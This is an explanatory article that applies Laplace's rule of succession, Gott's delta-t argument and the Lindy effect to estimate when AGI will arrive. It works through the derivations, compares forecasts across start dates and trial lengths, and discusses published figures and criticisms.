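# Estimating when AGI will arrive by applying Laplace's rule to the years since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop

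## The argument and the rule behind it

Laplace's rule of succession is an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from a record of past trials, even when the event has never happened. Some forecasters apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that can do the full range of human mental work. They reason that people have tried to build AGI since 1956 and every year has ended without it, so the chance that the next year brings AGI is 1/(N+2), where N is the number of failed years. At the end of 2026, N is 70, and the formula gives 1/72, or about 1.4%.

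The arithmetic takes seconds. The choices behind it take longer to explain, beginning with what would count as a success.

### What counts as AGI, and why the count starts in 1956

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report on this way of forecasting, defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The definition covers both a single program that does everything and a collection of narrower programs that do so together. Even if a program can beat every living chess player, the year still counts as a failure if there are many other cognitive tasks that software cannot do.

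The price matters too. In a talk to a student club at Stanford in January 2020, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said that a machine that did a person's thinking would change the world drastically at $10 an hour but hardly at all at $500,000 an hour, because almost nobody earns that much for thinking.

The count starts with the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence, a workshop held for six to eight weeks at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that any feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The four organisers wanted machines that used language, formed concepts and improved themselves, and they hoped that a well-chosen group could make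 "a significant advance" on at least one such problem in a single summer. They worried less about slow computers than about nobody knowing how to write programs that took full advantage of them.

Most people date AI research from the Dartmouth workshop because the workshop's proposal gave the field its name and made the whole of human intelligence its target. The date is partly a convention, since scientists had already met to discuss thinking machines, for instance in Paris in 1951. Davidson tests a starting date by asking whether the failures before it carry much information about the chance of success after it. The failure to build AGI in 1850 is very weak evidence about how hard the task is, because nobody then had a working computer. The years after 1956 are more informative because a research field was working on the problem. If each calendar year counts as one trial, the first trial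 is 1957 and the seventieth is 2026.

### Deriving the rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published his first major article on statistics in 1774. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes it as the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, which means reasoning backwards from observed results to the unknown chance that produced them. A gambler who knows a coin is fair can work out how often to expect heads, but Laplace wanted to use a record of heads and tails to form a belief about the coin's chance of landing heads.

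Laplace's most famous example is the sunrise. For someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, he put the probability that it rises tomorrow at (N+1)/(N+2). He took history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to one, in a passage that the blog post *The sun always rises?* (2009) reproduces. For AGI, the unbroken run is a run of failures, so the probability that it continues is (N+1)/(N+2) and the probability that it breaks is 1/(N+2).

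Laplace added that this probability of a sunrise is too low for anyone who understands why the sun rises and sees no reason for it to stop, as Peter Gleeson points out in an article for freeCodeCamp. The rule is meant for someone who has only the past record to go on.

The derivation is easier to follow with an urn that holds white and black balls in unknown proportion. Once a year someone draws a ball and puts it back, and AGI arrives in the first year the ball is white. If we knew the share of white balls, p, the chance of AGI arriving next year would be p. Since we do not know p, we have to spread our belief over all the values it might have.

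Before the first draw, Laplace's method treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. A prior is a degree of belief held before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the belief held afterward. A uniform prior is a natural way to express ignorance, but it is a choice. Laplace warned in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that where cases are not equally possible, weighing them is "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

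Now someone draws a black ball. This is more likely if the urn is mostly black, so belief should shift towards the mostly black urns. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs, gives the size of the shift. It multiplies the belief in each value of p by (1 − p), the chance of drawing a black ball from such an urn, and then rescales the results so that they total 1 again. Before rescaling, p = 0.9 keeps a tenth of its weight and p = 0.1 keeps nine tenths. The value p = 0, on which AGI never arrives, keeps all its weight, while p = 1, on which it arrives every year, is ruled out.

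After N black balls, the original weight on a yearly chance p is multiplied by (1 − p)^N. After 70 failures, a yearly chance of 10% keeps about 1/1,600 of its original weight, while a yearly chance of 1% keeps about half.

What remains is to turn this spread of belief into one number. If an urn is equally likely to hold 10% or 30% white balls, the chance that the next ball is white is 20%, the average of the two. The same holds for a continuous spread: take the average of p, weighted by how strongly we believe in each value. After N failures the posterior has the density (N+1)(1 − p)^N, and its average is

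∫₀¹ p (N+1)(1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N+2).

A second proof needs no calculus. Suppose a marker lands at a random point p on a line from 0 to 1. Each year a dart lands at a random point on the same line, and it counts as a success if it is to the left of the marker, which happens with probability p. After N failures, all the darts are to the right of the marker, so the marker is the leftmost of N+1 points. Next year's dart succeeds only if it lands to the left of all of them. Since all N+2 points are placed at random, the newest is as likely as any other to be the leftmost. Its chance is therefore 1/(N+2), whatever the order of the earlier points.

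| Failed years (N) | Density of belief over p | Chance of success next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 = 50% |
| 1 | 2(1 − p) | 1/3, about 33% |
| 2 | 3(1 − p)^2 | 1/4 = 25% |
| 70 | 71(1 − p)^70 | 1/72, about 1.4% |

Early failures lower the estimate the most. The first cuts it from 50% to 33%, while the seventieth cuts it only from 1.41% to 1.39%. Davidson's main objection, discussed in a later section, is to the 50% in the top row. The 1.4% is the average of a lopsided distribution of possible yearly chances. After seventy failures, slightly more than half of the probability is on chances below 1%, and less than 3% is on chances above 5%.

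A shortcut to the same answer is to add one imagined success and one imagined failure to the record, then divide successes by trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, says that anyone who knows a trial can go either way may add them. Seventy real failures then become 71 failures and one success, which gives a chance of 1/72. Without the imagined trials, the estimate would be 0/70, and it would have been zero after a single failed year. Davidson, who believes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap introduced these "virtual observations", admits that it is funny to imagine observations made before anyone has observed anything, but finds them a useful way to think about the rule.

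### What the number is for

A forecaster could instead study the technology, asking how much computing power AGI would take to train, when someone will be able to afford it, which problems remain unsolved, and how far the best current systems fall short. Forecasters call this approach the inside view. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Davidson wrote his report, included these questions in the blog post it published with the report. Forecasters taking the outside view set such details aside and consider how long efforts of this general kind tend to take. Laplace's rule is an extreme case of the outside view because it uses only the length of the effort and the lack of success.

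One reason to start with Laplace's rule is that people who based their predictions on the technology have a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. This doesn't show that a formula would have done better, but a forecaster who starts with a number that doesn't depend on hunches about the technology can at least see how much each later adjustment changes it.

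Davidson imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and receives one message a year, with the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used, and whether anyone has built AGI. Laplace's rule gives a starting estimate of the probability of AGI for someone who is told even less, only "not yet" each year. A forecaster can then revise that estimate using everything the person in isolation has missed. Davidson describes the probabilities in the report as reasonable degrees of belief rather than objective chances, and the 1/72 is also a degree of belief.

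### Where the argument came from

Nobody has a clear claim to have invented the argument. Davidson disclaims credit for it, and a footnote in the copy of the report on Open Philanthropy's site points to informal discussions in the effective altruism community and to a 2013 paper, *Predicting AGI*. In that paper, Fallenstein and Mennen estimated when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains before AGI, rather than when AGI will arrive. They argued for a Pareto distribution, whose long tail gives meaningful probability to very distant dates, and Laplace's rule was one of their three grounds for it. Their model gave a 13% chance that researchers would have this clear idea within 30 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Benja Fallenstein was a research associate, released the paper on 1 December 2013.

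Shlegeris used the plain version of the rule in the Stanford talk. He told the club that sixty years of trying gave a 1 in 62 chance of AGI in the next year. He got sixty years by dating the first AI conference to 1960; counting from 1956 would have given him 1 in 65. Davidson's report, published in March 2021, starts with the rule, using 64 failures to get a chance of 1/66, but most of the report is about correcting the rule. Epoch AI's explainer, published in June 2022, counts 65 failures, which gives a chance of 1/67, or about 1.5%, that AGI would arrive in 2022.

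By then the rule had critics as well as users, and its defenders have mostly argued that better information is scarce. *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, an entry in the personal wiki Issawiki, compares the forecaster to someone who has never seen a building and has to guess how long one will stand. The guess would be wrong, but with so little data any other method would go wrong too.

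Shlegeris conceded that this was "not the best argument in the world", but he thought that fewer than ten arguments were as simple and as good. He valued it because people who use it are at least "limiting how much of an idiot" they can be. He had in mind people who announce a 50% chance of nuclear war with China within three years. By his rough count, nuclear weapons had existed for 80 years without such a war, so the rule gives a probability of under 4% for the next three years. Anyone who still says 50% has to explain why those three years would be so different from the previous 80.

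An audience member replied that the rule limits nothing, because a suitable choice of prior will produce any answer. Shlegeris answered only that people who reason this way seem to him to end up less foolish in practice. The objection is mathematically correct, and he offered no data against it. The rule constrains forecasters only if they choose the uniform prior, the starting date and the length of a trial before looking at the result. Forecasters who have chosen that prior, 1956 and calendar years get 1/72 whether or not they like it, and need a reason to move away from it.

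## Calculating the chance of AGI over different horizons

The 1/72 figure is the chance of AGI arriving in 2027 alone. People choosing a career or drafting a law with AGI in mind need the chance over ten or fifty years, which takes a little more arithmetic.

### The formula

Counting from 1956 gives N = 70 years without AGI at the end of 2026. The horizon, h, is the number of future years the estimate covers. The chance of AGI within that horizon is 1 minus the product of the chances that each of those years ends without AGI.

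The chance that 2027 fails is 71/72. If it does fail, the record holds 71 failures, so the chance that 2028 fails too is 72/73. The chance that both fail is 71/72 × 72/73, and because the 72s cancel, this is 71/73. Every further year cancels in the same way, until only the first numerator and the last denominator remain:

(N+1)/(N+2) × (N+2)/(N+3) × … × (N+h)/(N+1+h) = (N+1)/(N+1+h).

The chance of AGI within h years is therefore **h/(N+1+h)**.

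The darts from the earlier proof give the same answer. After N failures there are N+1 points on the line, counting the marker, and h more darts will be thrown. AGI arrives if one of the new darts is the leftmost of all N+1+h points. Each point is equally likely to be the leftmost, and h of them are new, so the probability is h/(N+1+h).

| Horizon | By the end of | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2027 | 1.4% |
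| 5 years | 2031 | 6.6% |
| 10 years | 2036 | 12.3% |
| 20 years | 2046 | 22.0% |
| 50 years | 2076 | 41.3% |
| 100 years | 2126 | 58.5% |

The chance reaches 50% when h equals N+1, so the median wait is 71 years, which puts the median arrival date in 2097. The chance reaches 25% after 24 years and 90% after 639 years.

Under Laplace's rule, the mean wait for AGI is infinite. If we knew the yearly chance p, the mean wait would be 1/p years, but the rule gives enough probability to values of p near zero to make the average of 1/p infinite. If we count every wait of more than 1,000 years as 1,000, the mean is about 193 years. With a cap of 10,000 years it is about 352, and each further tenfold increase in the cap adds about 163 years.

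A very different model also gives an infinite mean wait. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats the time until an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, as a random quantity that depends on how strongly progress responds to research effort. If we knew the strength of this response exactly, very long waits would be exponentially rare. But if it might be only just strong enough for an explosion, the chance of waiting longer than t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and the mean wait is infinite even though the explosion is certain to come. Yet the median wait in the paper's illustrative example is only 17.3 months. An infinite mean is therefore a poor guide to how soon an event is likely, and the median is the better summary.

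### Why the yearly chance has to fall

A common mistake is to calculate 1/72 once and apply it to every future year. Over fifty years, this gives 1 − (71/72)^50, or 50%, instead of the correct 41%. Over a hundred years, it gives 75% instead of 58%. The error is small over ten years, 13.1% instead of 12.3%.

Under Laplace's rule, the hazard rate of AGI, which is the chance that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived yet, falls with every failure. This is because we don't know the yearly chance, and each failure is evidence that it is low. A fixed chance would be right for a die with 72 faces, because rolling it teaches us nothing new about the die. If every year from 2027 to 2075 passes without AGI, there will have been 119 failures, and the chance for 2076 will be 1/121.

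This mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet. A formula on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site treats each past day as a trial, uses Laplace's rule to find the chance for one day, and applies that same chance to every day left in the forecasting period. This makes little difference for a question that closes in a few months and has decades of data. For AGI over fifty years, however, the formula gives 51%, while Laplace's rule with daily trials gives just under 42%.

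### Checking published figures

Shlegeris told the Stanford club that the rule suggests a chance of "around 40%" for AGI within fifty years. With his count of 60 failures, the exact figure is 50/111, or 45%. He also put the median wait at around 60 years, which is within a year of the exact value.

Davidson counted 64 failures by the end of 2020 and found a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The formula gives 16/81, or 19.8%. The product printed in his report has an extra factor, 81/82, after the 80/81 where it should end. This raises the answer only to 20.7%, which is still 20% when rounded to one digit, as he does. His figure of 61% by 2120 is also correct.

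The forecaster Nuño Sempere made the fixed-rate mistake in a comment on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). He assumed that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2028 and calculated a 10.4% chance that it would arrive in the following eight years. He used a chance of 1/73 for all eight years, but the rule gives 1/74 for the first year and less for each later year. The exact answer is 8/81, or 9.9%. He was arguing that the rule's estimate is not unreasonably high, and the correct figure supports that argument equally well.

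### Running the rule at past dates

The table shows how the rule's forecasts change over time. It lists the forecasts the rule would have given at the end of four different years, always counting from 1956.

| Forecast made at the end of | Chance of AGI within ten years | Median date | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 48% | 1977 | 15% |
| 1986 | 24% | 2017 | 44% |
| 2006 | 16% | 2057 | 72% |
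| 2026 | 12% | 2097 | – |

Each year without AGI makes the median arrival date two years later. One is the year that has passed, and the other is the year that the rule adds to the median wait. Someone who had applied the rule every year since 1966 would have moved the median date 120 years later over those 60 years.

The forecasts are consistent with one another, because a forecaster in 1966 could have calculated that ten more years without AGI would move the median date from 1977 to 1997. The last column is a better test of the forecasts. A forecaster in 1966 would have given only a 15% chance to a wait as long as the one that followed, which suggests that the early estimates were too high. One failed forecast cannot prove this, since outcomes with a 15% chance are fairly common. The waits since 1986 and 2006 have not been surprising so far under the forecasts made in those years.

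### Moving the start date

The rule's estimate depends on N, which depends on when the count begins. A later start means fewer failures and so a higher estimated chance of AGI.

| Start | Reason for choosing it | Chance within ten years of 2026 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers begin to treat reasoning as the manipulation of symbols | 2.6% | 2403 |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 10.9% | 2108 |
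| 1950 | Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think | 11.5% | 2103 |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 12.3% | 2097 |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 27.0% | 2053 |
| 2012 | Neural networks begin to dominate image recognition | 40.0% | 2041 |

Moving the start date by a few years around 1956 barely changes the ten-year chance of AGI, but moving it to 2012 more than triples it. The argument for a late start is that AGI may need computers of a kind that nobody had in 1970, in which case the failures of the 1970s are weak evidence about the 2030s. Davidson suggests 2000 because he estimates that a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a brain has around then. In his test, moving the start from 1800 to 2000 raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 43%.

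One could also argue for starting the count much earlier, since people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC gives a ten-year chance of about 0.1%. Davidson objects that this gives ancient years the same weight as modern ones, although technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times. He therefore weights the early years by world population, economic growth or technological progress, scaled so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average one trial each. The nearly 7,000 years before Dartmouth then count as between 139 and 220 trials. Adding the 70 trials since Dartmouth gives a ten-year chance of between 3.3% and 4.5%.

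When no single start date stands out, Davidson advises averaging the results from several plausible ones. The central estimate in Davidson's report puts 85% of the weight on an early start date and 15% on a late one. With those weights on 1956 and 2000, Laplace's rule gives a 14.5% chance of AGI within ten years.

A more careful average also adjusts the weights for how well each start date fits the record. Under the rule, the chance of seeing only failures was 1/27 for the 26 years counted from 2000, but only 1/71 for the 70 years counted from 1956. Adjusting for this raises the weight on 2000 from 15% to 32%, and the average to 17%. The adjustment favours later start dates because fewer years of failure have followed them.

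### Changing the length of a trial

Nothing in the history of AI makes a year the natural length for a trial. A student at Shlegeris's talk pointed out that he could just as well have used seconds. Shlegeris replied that shorter trials each have a lower chance of success, but there are more of them. These two effects nearly cancel, and the remaining difference can be calculated from the formula.

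Suppose each trial lasts d years. The record then holds N/d failures and the horizon holds h/d trials. Putting these into the formula and multiplying top and bottom by d gives

chance of AGI within h years = h/(N+h+d).

After 70 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(80+d), where d is the length of a trial in years. The chance is 10/90 (11.1%) with ten-year trials and 10/81 (12.3%) with one-year trials. It approaches 10/80 (12.5%) as trials get shorter.

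| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years after 1956 | Chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99% | 12.5% |

The middle column shows where the choice matters. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains it with two seismologists in an imaginary region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Both apply the same rule to the same data, but Ada treats the decade as one failed trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade, while Byron treats it as ten yearly failed trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade into n trials gives a chance of (n+1)/(2n+1), which approaches 1/2 as n grows.

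Ada and Byron disagree because they began with different beliefs. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long the trial is. So before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance, while Byron, who used yearly trials, gave it 1/11. Applying the rule to AGI with ten-year trials likewise assumes a 50% chance of success in the first decade after Dartmouth, while using yearly trials assumes a 91% chance.

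Sempere argued that the unit stops mattering once some time has passed. When he repeated his calculation in days, he got 10.2% instead of 10.4%, although the daily version also covered a slightly shorter period. Davidson agreed, but pointed out that the unit stops mattering only after so many failures that the rule would have led us to expect AGI already. The formula supports this. When the trial length d is small compared with N, it makes little difference, but the 1956 probability of N years of failure, d/(N+d), is also small. For N = 70, that probability was 1/8 with ten-year trials, 1/71 with yearly trials, and about 1/25,600 with daily trials.

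Counting trials in researcher-years or computing power instead of time makes much more difference. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), such choices, together with assumptions about how fast AI research is growing, move the central estimates of Davidson's framework from mid-century to as early as the 2030s.

### The time-invariant rule

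Letting d shrink to zero removes the choice of trial length altogether. If T is the time since the start, the chance of AGI within a further time h is

h/(T+h).

Sevilla and Erdil call this the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. With T = 70, it gives a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years and a 41.7% chance within fifty, with a median wait of 70 years. Only the ratio of h to T matters, so the unit of time doesn't affect the answer. J. Richard Gott's argument, the subject of the next section, leads to the same formula. As explained on the blog Entropic Thoughts, the ordinary rule gives an answer very close to the limit when the trials are short, so in practice the limit merely saves us from working with large numbers.

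The time-invariant rule still depends on an assumption about how likely AGI was to begin with. Suppose successes come at random, at an unknown average rate of λ per year. Sevilla and Erdil looked for a prior on λ that stays the same whatever unit of time we use, and found that it must be proportional to 1/λ. This prior works well for earthquakes that have already happened a few times. For an event that has never happened, it puts so much weight on rates near zero that the chance of a success is zero, however long the horizon.

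To avoid this, they add one imagined success. This multiplies the prior by λ, which makes it flat, so that every rate from zero upwards has equal weight. After T years without a success, the density of belief over λ is T e^(−λT). The chance that a further h years bring no success is e^(−λh) if the rate is λ, and averaging over all the possible rates gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−λh) T e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T+h).

Subtracting this from 1 gives h/(T+h) again.

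Sevilla and Erdil warn that the imagined success makes very low rates unlikely by assumption. They write that when there is good reason to expect a long wait, the rule offers "poor guidance" until the record is long enough to outweigh the prior. At the end of the first day of the Dartmouth workshop, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the second day.

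## Comparing the result with Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

The formula h/(T+h) also follows from an argument that uses no trials or success rates. The physicist J. Richard Gott thought of it in 1969 on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and published it in *Nature* in 1993. He assumed only that he was seeing the wall at a random moment in its existence.

### Gott's delta-t argument

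Gott called his reasoning the delta-t argument. The Copernican principle is the idea that we should not assume we occupy a special place in the universe, and Gott extended it to time. If there is nothing special about the moment when we observe something, we are as likely to be in the first tenth of its life as in the last tenth.

Let T be its age and F the unknown time it has left. The fraction of its life already over is T/(T+F), and on Gott's premise this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least another h years only if the fraction is no greater than T/(T+h). A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability x of being no greater than x, so

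chance of lasting at least another h years = T/(T+h).

There was a 50% chance that Gott's visit fell in the middle half of the wall's life. If a quarter of its life was over, it had 24 years left, and if three quarters were over, it had 2.7 years left. Gott therefore estimated a 50% chance that the wall would last between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit, and Gott then felt compelled to publish the method, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Lindy Effect* (2023).

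Applied to AGI, Gott's argument and the Lindy effect concern the period of AI research without AGI, which is 70 years old at the end of 2026.

| Probability | Wait for AGI | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Less than 70 years | By 2096 |
| 50% | 23 to 210 years | 2050 to 2236 |
| 95% | 1.8 to 2,730 years | 2028 to 4756 |

Gott preferred 95% intervals because he took 95% as the standard for a scientific prediction. These intervals always run from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times it. The longest wait is therefore 1,521 times the shortest, which is too wide a range to plan with.

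Subtracting Gott's formula from 1 gives h/(T+h), which is the time-invariant rule. Sevilla and Erdil derived that rule by assuming that AGI has a constant but unknown chance of arriving at each moment. Gott's argument doesn't assume this. The wait for AGI could have a fixed but unknown length, and the formula would still hold for someone observing at a random point during the wait.

### Versions of the Lindy effect

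Gott's median forecast, that a thing will last as long again as it already has, is one version of the Lindy effect. The name comes from a 1964 anecdote about customers of Lindy's deli, who predicted how long a comedian's career would last from his past exposure. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned this into "Lindy's Law" in 1982, and Nassim Taleb popularized it in *Antifragile* (2012). Taleb's example was a book that has been in print for forty years and should stay in print for another forty.

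Ord points out that people use the name for several different claims. The loosest is that remaining life expectancy grows with age. The stricter ones also specify how much remains, and they lead to a Pareto distribution, in which

chance of lasting at least another h years = (T/(T+h))^α.

If the median remaining life always equals the age, the exponent α is 1, which gives Gott's formula. Mandelbrot and Taleb wrote about the mean, and if the mean remaining life always equals the age, α is 2. The two claims are incompatible because the mean remaining life is infinite when α = 1, and the median remaining life is 41% of the age when α = 2.

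Taleb has since proposed a mechanism that gives a third exponent. In it, everything starts with the same robustness, which then drifts up or down at random, and a thing ends when its robustness falls below some minimum. This gives α = 1/2, so the median remaining life is three times the age.

| Version | α | Chance of AGI within ten years | Within fifty years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
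| Mean wait equals the age | 2 | 23% | 66% | 29 years |
| Median wait equals the age | 1 | 12.5% | 42% | 70 years |
| Random walk | 1/2 | 6.5% | 24% | 210 years |

Unless the version is specified, a "Lindy" forecast could therefore mean a ten-year chance of AGI anywhere from 6.5% to 23%. The random walk is hard to apply to AI research because it would require the field to move away from AGI as often as towards it. The choice between the other two depends on how the hazard rate of AGI changes over time.

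### Why uncertainty is enough

Taleb attributes the Lindy effect to some things growing more robust as they survive shocks. This explanation would be odd for AGI, because it implies that each year of research makes AGI harder to build. Ord shows that the effect can arise without any such change. A radioactive atom of an unknown isotope does not age, but the longer it goes without decaying, the longer we should expect to wait. The yearly chance of AGI falls under Laplace's rule for the same reason.

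The time-invariant rule gives equal weight to every constant rate from zero upwards. Ord instead sets a maximum rate, K, and the average chance of lasting until time t is then

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

When Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). If AGI has not arrived after T years, the chance that it will not arrive in the next h years is then about T/(T+h), as in Gott's argument. This approximation can be accurate even when K is small. If the hazard rate of AGI cannot exceed 10% a year, Kt is already 7 after 70 years, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is within a tenth of a percentage point of the 12.5% given by Gott's formula.

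The Lindy effect can hold even if the hazard is rising. When the hazard grows in proportion to t^β and only its scale is unknown, Ord finds that the exponent α is β + 1. If the hazard grows in proportion to the age of the field, β is 1, so α is 2 and the chance of AGI within ten years is 23%. This would suit a forecaster who thinks AGI was twice as likely to arrive in 2026 as in 1991, when the field was half as old.

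Ord also finds that the Lindy effect fails under two conditions. The first is that the hazard rate has a minimum. If we knew that AGI had at least a 1% chance of arriving each year, the median wait could never exceed 69 years, however many years had passed without it. The second is that the hazard rate grows exponentially. The human risk of death does this in later life, which may be why nobody expects an 80-year-old to live another 80 years.

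If the hazard grows exponentially at rate g and its scale is unknown, the chance of lasting another h years approaches e^(−gh), which does not depend on the age T. If the hazard of AGI doubles every five years, the median wait is about five years, as it would have been in 1976. Whether 70 years of failure should make us expect a long wait therefore depends on how fast the chance of success has been growing, which we cannot determine from the length of the record.

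### The tests and the dispute over them

Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays that were running on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% intervals. He also tested it on the 313 world leaders in power in 1993. The intervals were correct for 94% of them, assuming that nobody still in power in 2016 would stay past the age of 100.

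These results are less impressive than they sound. The prediction for a play that had been running for a year would count as correct if the play closed between nine days and 39 years later. Ord also shows that such estimates are well calibrated for almost anything, including things that don't show the Lindy effect.

Suppose that once a year we estimate that each person in a population will live as long again as they already have. The estimate is too low in the first half of each life and too high in the second, so half of all the estimates will be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of lifespans. The method is calibrated, meaning that it errs equally often in each direction, but it is not accurate. It predicts that a one-year-old will live one more year and an 80-year-old another 80. An estimate from a life table is just as well calibrated and usually much closer. Gott's median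 estimate is also the most accurate one only when lifespans follow the α = 1 distribution.

In 1999 the physicist Carlton Caves tested the difference with dogs. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each of them he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had a 50% chance of reaching that age, so Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall. Gott declined, saying he didn't do bets. All six dogs had died by the time Caves (2008) wrote *Predicting future duration from present age*, and he would have won every bet.

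Gott replied that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. Caves thinks this reply concedes the argument. It is trivially true that about half of a random sample of dogs are in the first half of their lives, but once we know that a dog is twelve, its prospects depend on how long dogs live. To estimate them, we take our earlier beliefs about the total lifespan, rule out everything under twelve years and rescale the rest. In general, this gives Gott's formula only if those earlier beliefs had a density proportional to 1/t², where t is the total lifespan. Such a density favours no particular length of time, so Caves concludes that the rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale.

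The time-invariant rule contains the same density. Sevilla and Erdil gave equal weight to every rate λ, and a constant rate λ gives a waiting time t the density λe^(−λt). Adding this up over all rates gives

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) dλ = 1/t².

The two derivations agree because they use the same prior on the total wait, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the 12.5% figure is right.

The philosophers Monton and Kierland (2006) defend the core of Gott's argument in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two spouting. Signs show that one has been going for minutes and the other for years. It would be much more surprising to see the older one stop just then than the younger one. They conclude that age is often evidence about future duration, even where Gott's exact percentages are wrong.

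Monton and Kierland's reply to Caves concerns a Bayesian version of the argument that Gott had endorsed. This version starts with a density of 1/t for the total duration t, which gives equal weight to every order of magnitude. It then multiplies that by another 1/t, because any particular age is a less likely observation in a longer life. Caves objects that long-lasting things are also more likely to be under way when somebody looks, which cancels the second factor. Monton and Kierland answer that the starting density can describe only the things under way now, in which case it already allows for this. Both sides have the mathematics right, but they disagree about whether the starting density should express ignorance about all things or only about those under way now, and ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer either.

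They agree on the more practical point, that knowledge about the process should replace Gott's rule. Caves gives an example with yearly attempts and a long run of failures, much like the AGI record. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. The assumption that every club had the same chance each year gave 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One result can't show which forecast was better, but the second used a fact about baseball that can't be learned from the length of the drought.

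AI research has identifiable time scales too. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, cites an OpenAI analysis in which the computing power used to train the largest neural networks had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. He also reports that machine learning enrollment at major universities grew about tenfold between 2007 and 2017. By Caves's standard, a forecaster who knows these figures should not rely on Gott's rule alone.

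### Counting observers instead of years

Alexey Turchin adapts Gott's argument to account for growth in the number of people interested in AI. He first applies the plain version, counting from 1951 to 2018, and gets a 50% chance of AI by 2085. He then picks a random observer instead of a random moment. Far more people now work on AI, or wonder when AGI will arrive, than did in the 1950s. If their number keeps growing until AGI arrives, most of them will have lived near the end of the wait, so a randomly chosen observer should expect to be near the end too. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's forum post about Davidson's report noted that with exponential growth, the median observer lives one doubling time before the end.

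Suppose that the total number of observers so far doubles every five years. A random observer has a 50% chance of belonging to the later half of everyone who will ever be in the group. In that case the total will less than double before AGI arrives, so AGI is less than five years away. By the same reasoning, there is a 75% chance that the total will grow less than fourfold, which puts AGI less than ten years away. In general,

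chance of AGI within h years = 1 − 2^(−h/5).

A commenter worked out this version in *greatest lower bound for agi*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, and concluded "AGI to 2030". The commenter counted 62 years since 1956, which dates the comment to about 2018. The commenter also gave the plain version, a 50% chance within 62 years, and divided that chance evenly into 0.81% a year. Gott's formula assigns more probability to the earlier years, with a chance of 1/63, or 1.6%, in the first.

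If we accept the five-year doubling, the 2030 conclusion follows, since the formula gives an 81% chance of AGI between the end of 2018 and the end of 2030. It also gives a 67% chance by the end of 2026. AGI has not arrived, which is mild evidence against the argument.

The older record is harder to explain. An earlier LessWrong post, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, cites figures showing that the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995. Anyone who had applied the formula in 1965 would have expected AGI by 1975 with 75% confidence. The same ten-year forecast would also have failed if made in 1975 or 1985. In 1965, the formula would have given only a 1 in 64 chance of thirty years without AGI.

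A defender could answer that few people were around to make those early mistakes, and that most observers will be right in the end. But that is calibration without accuracy, as with the ages, because it doesn't help us tell whether we are living in the last decade before AGI or in another like the 1970s.

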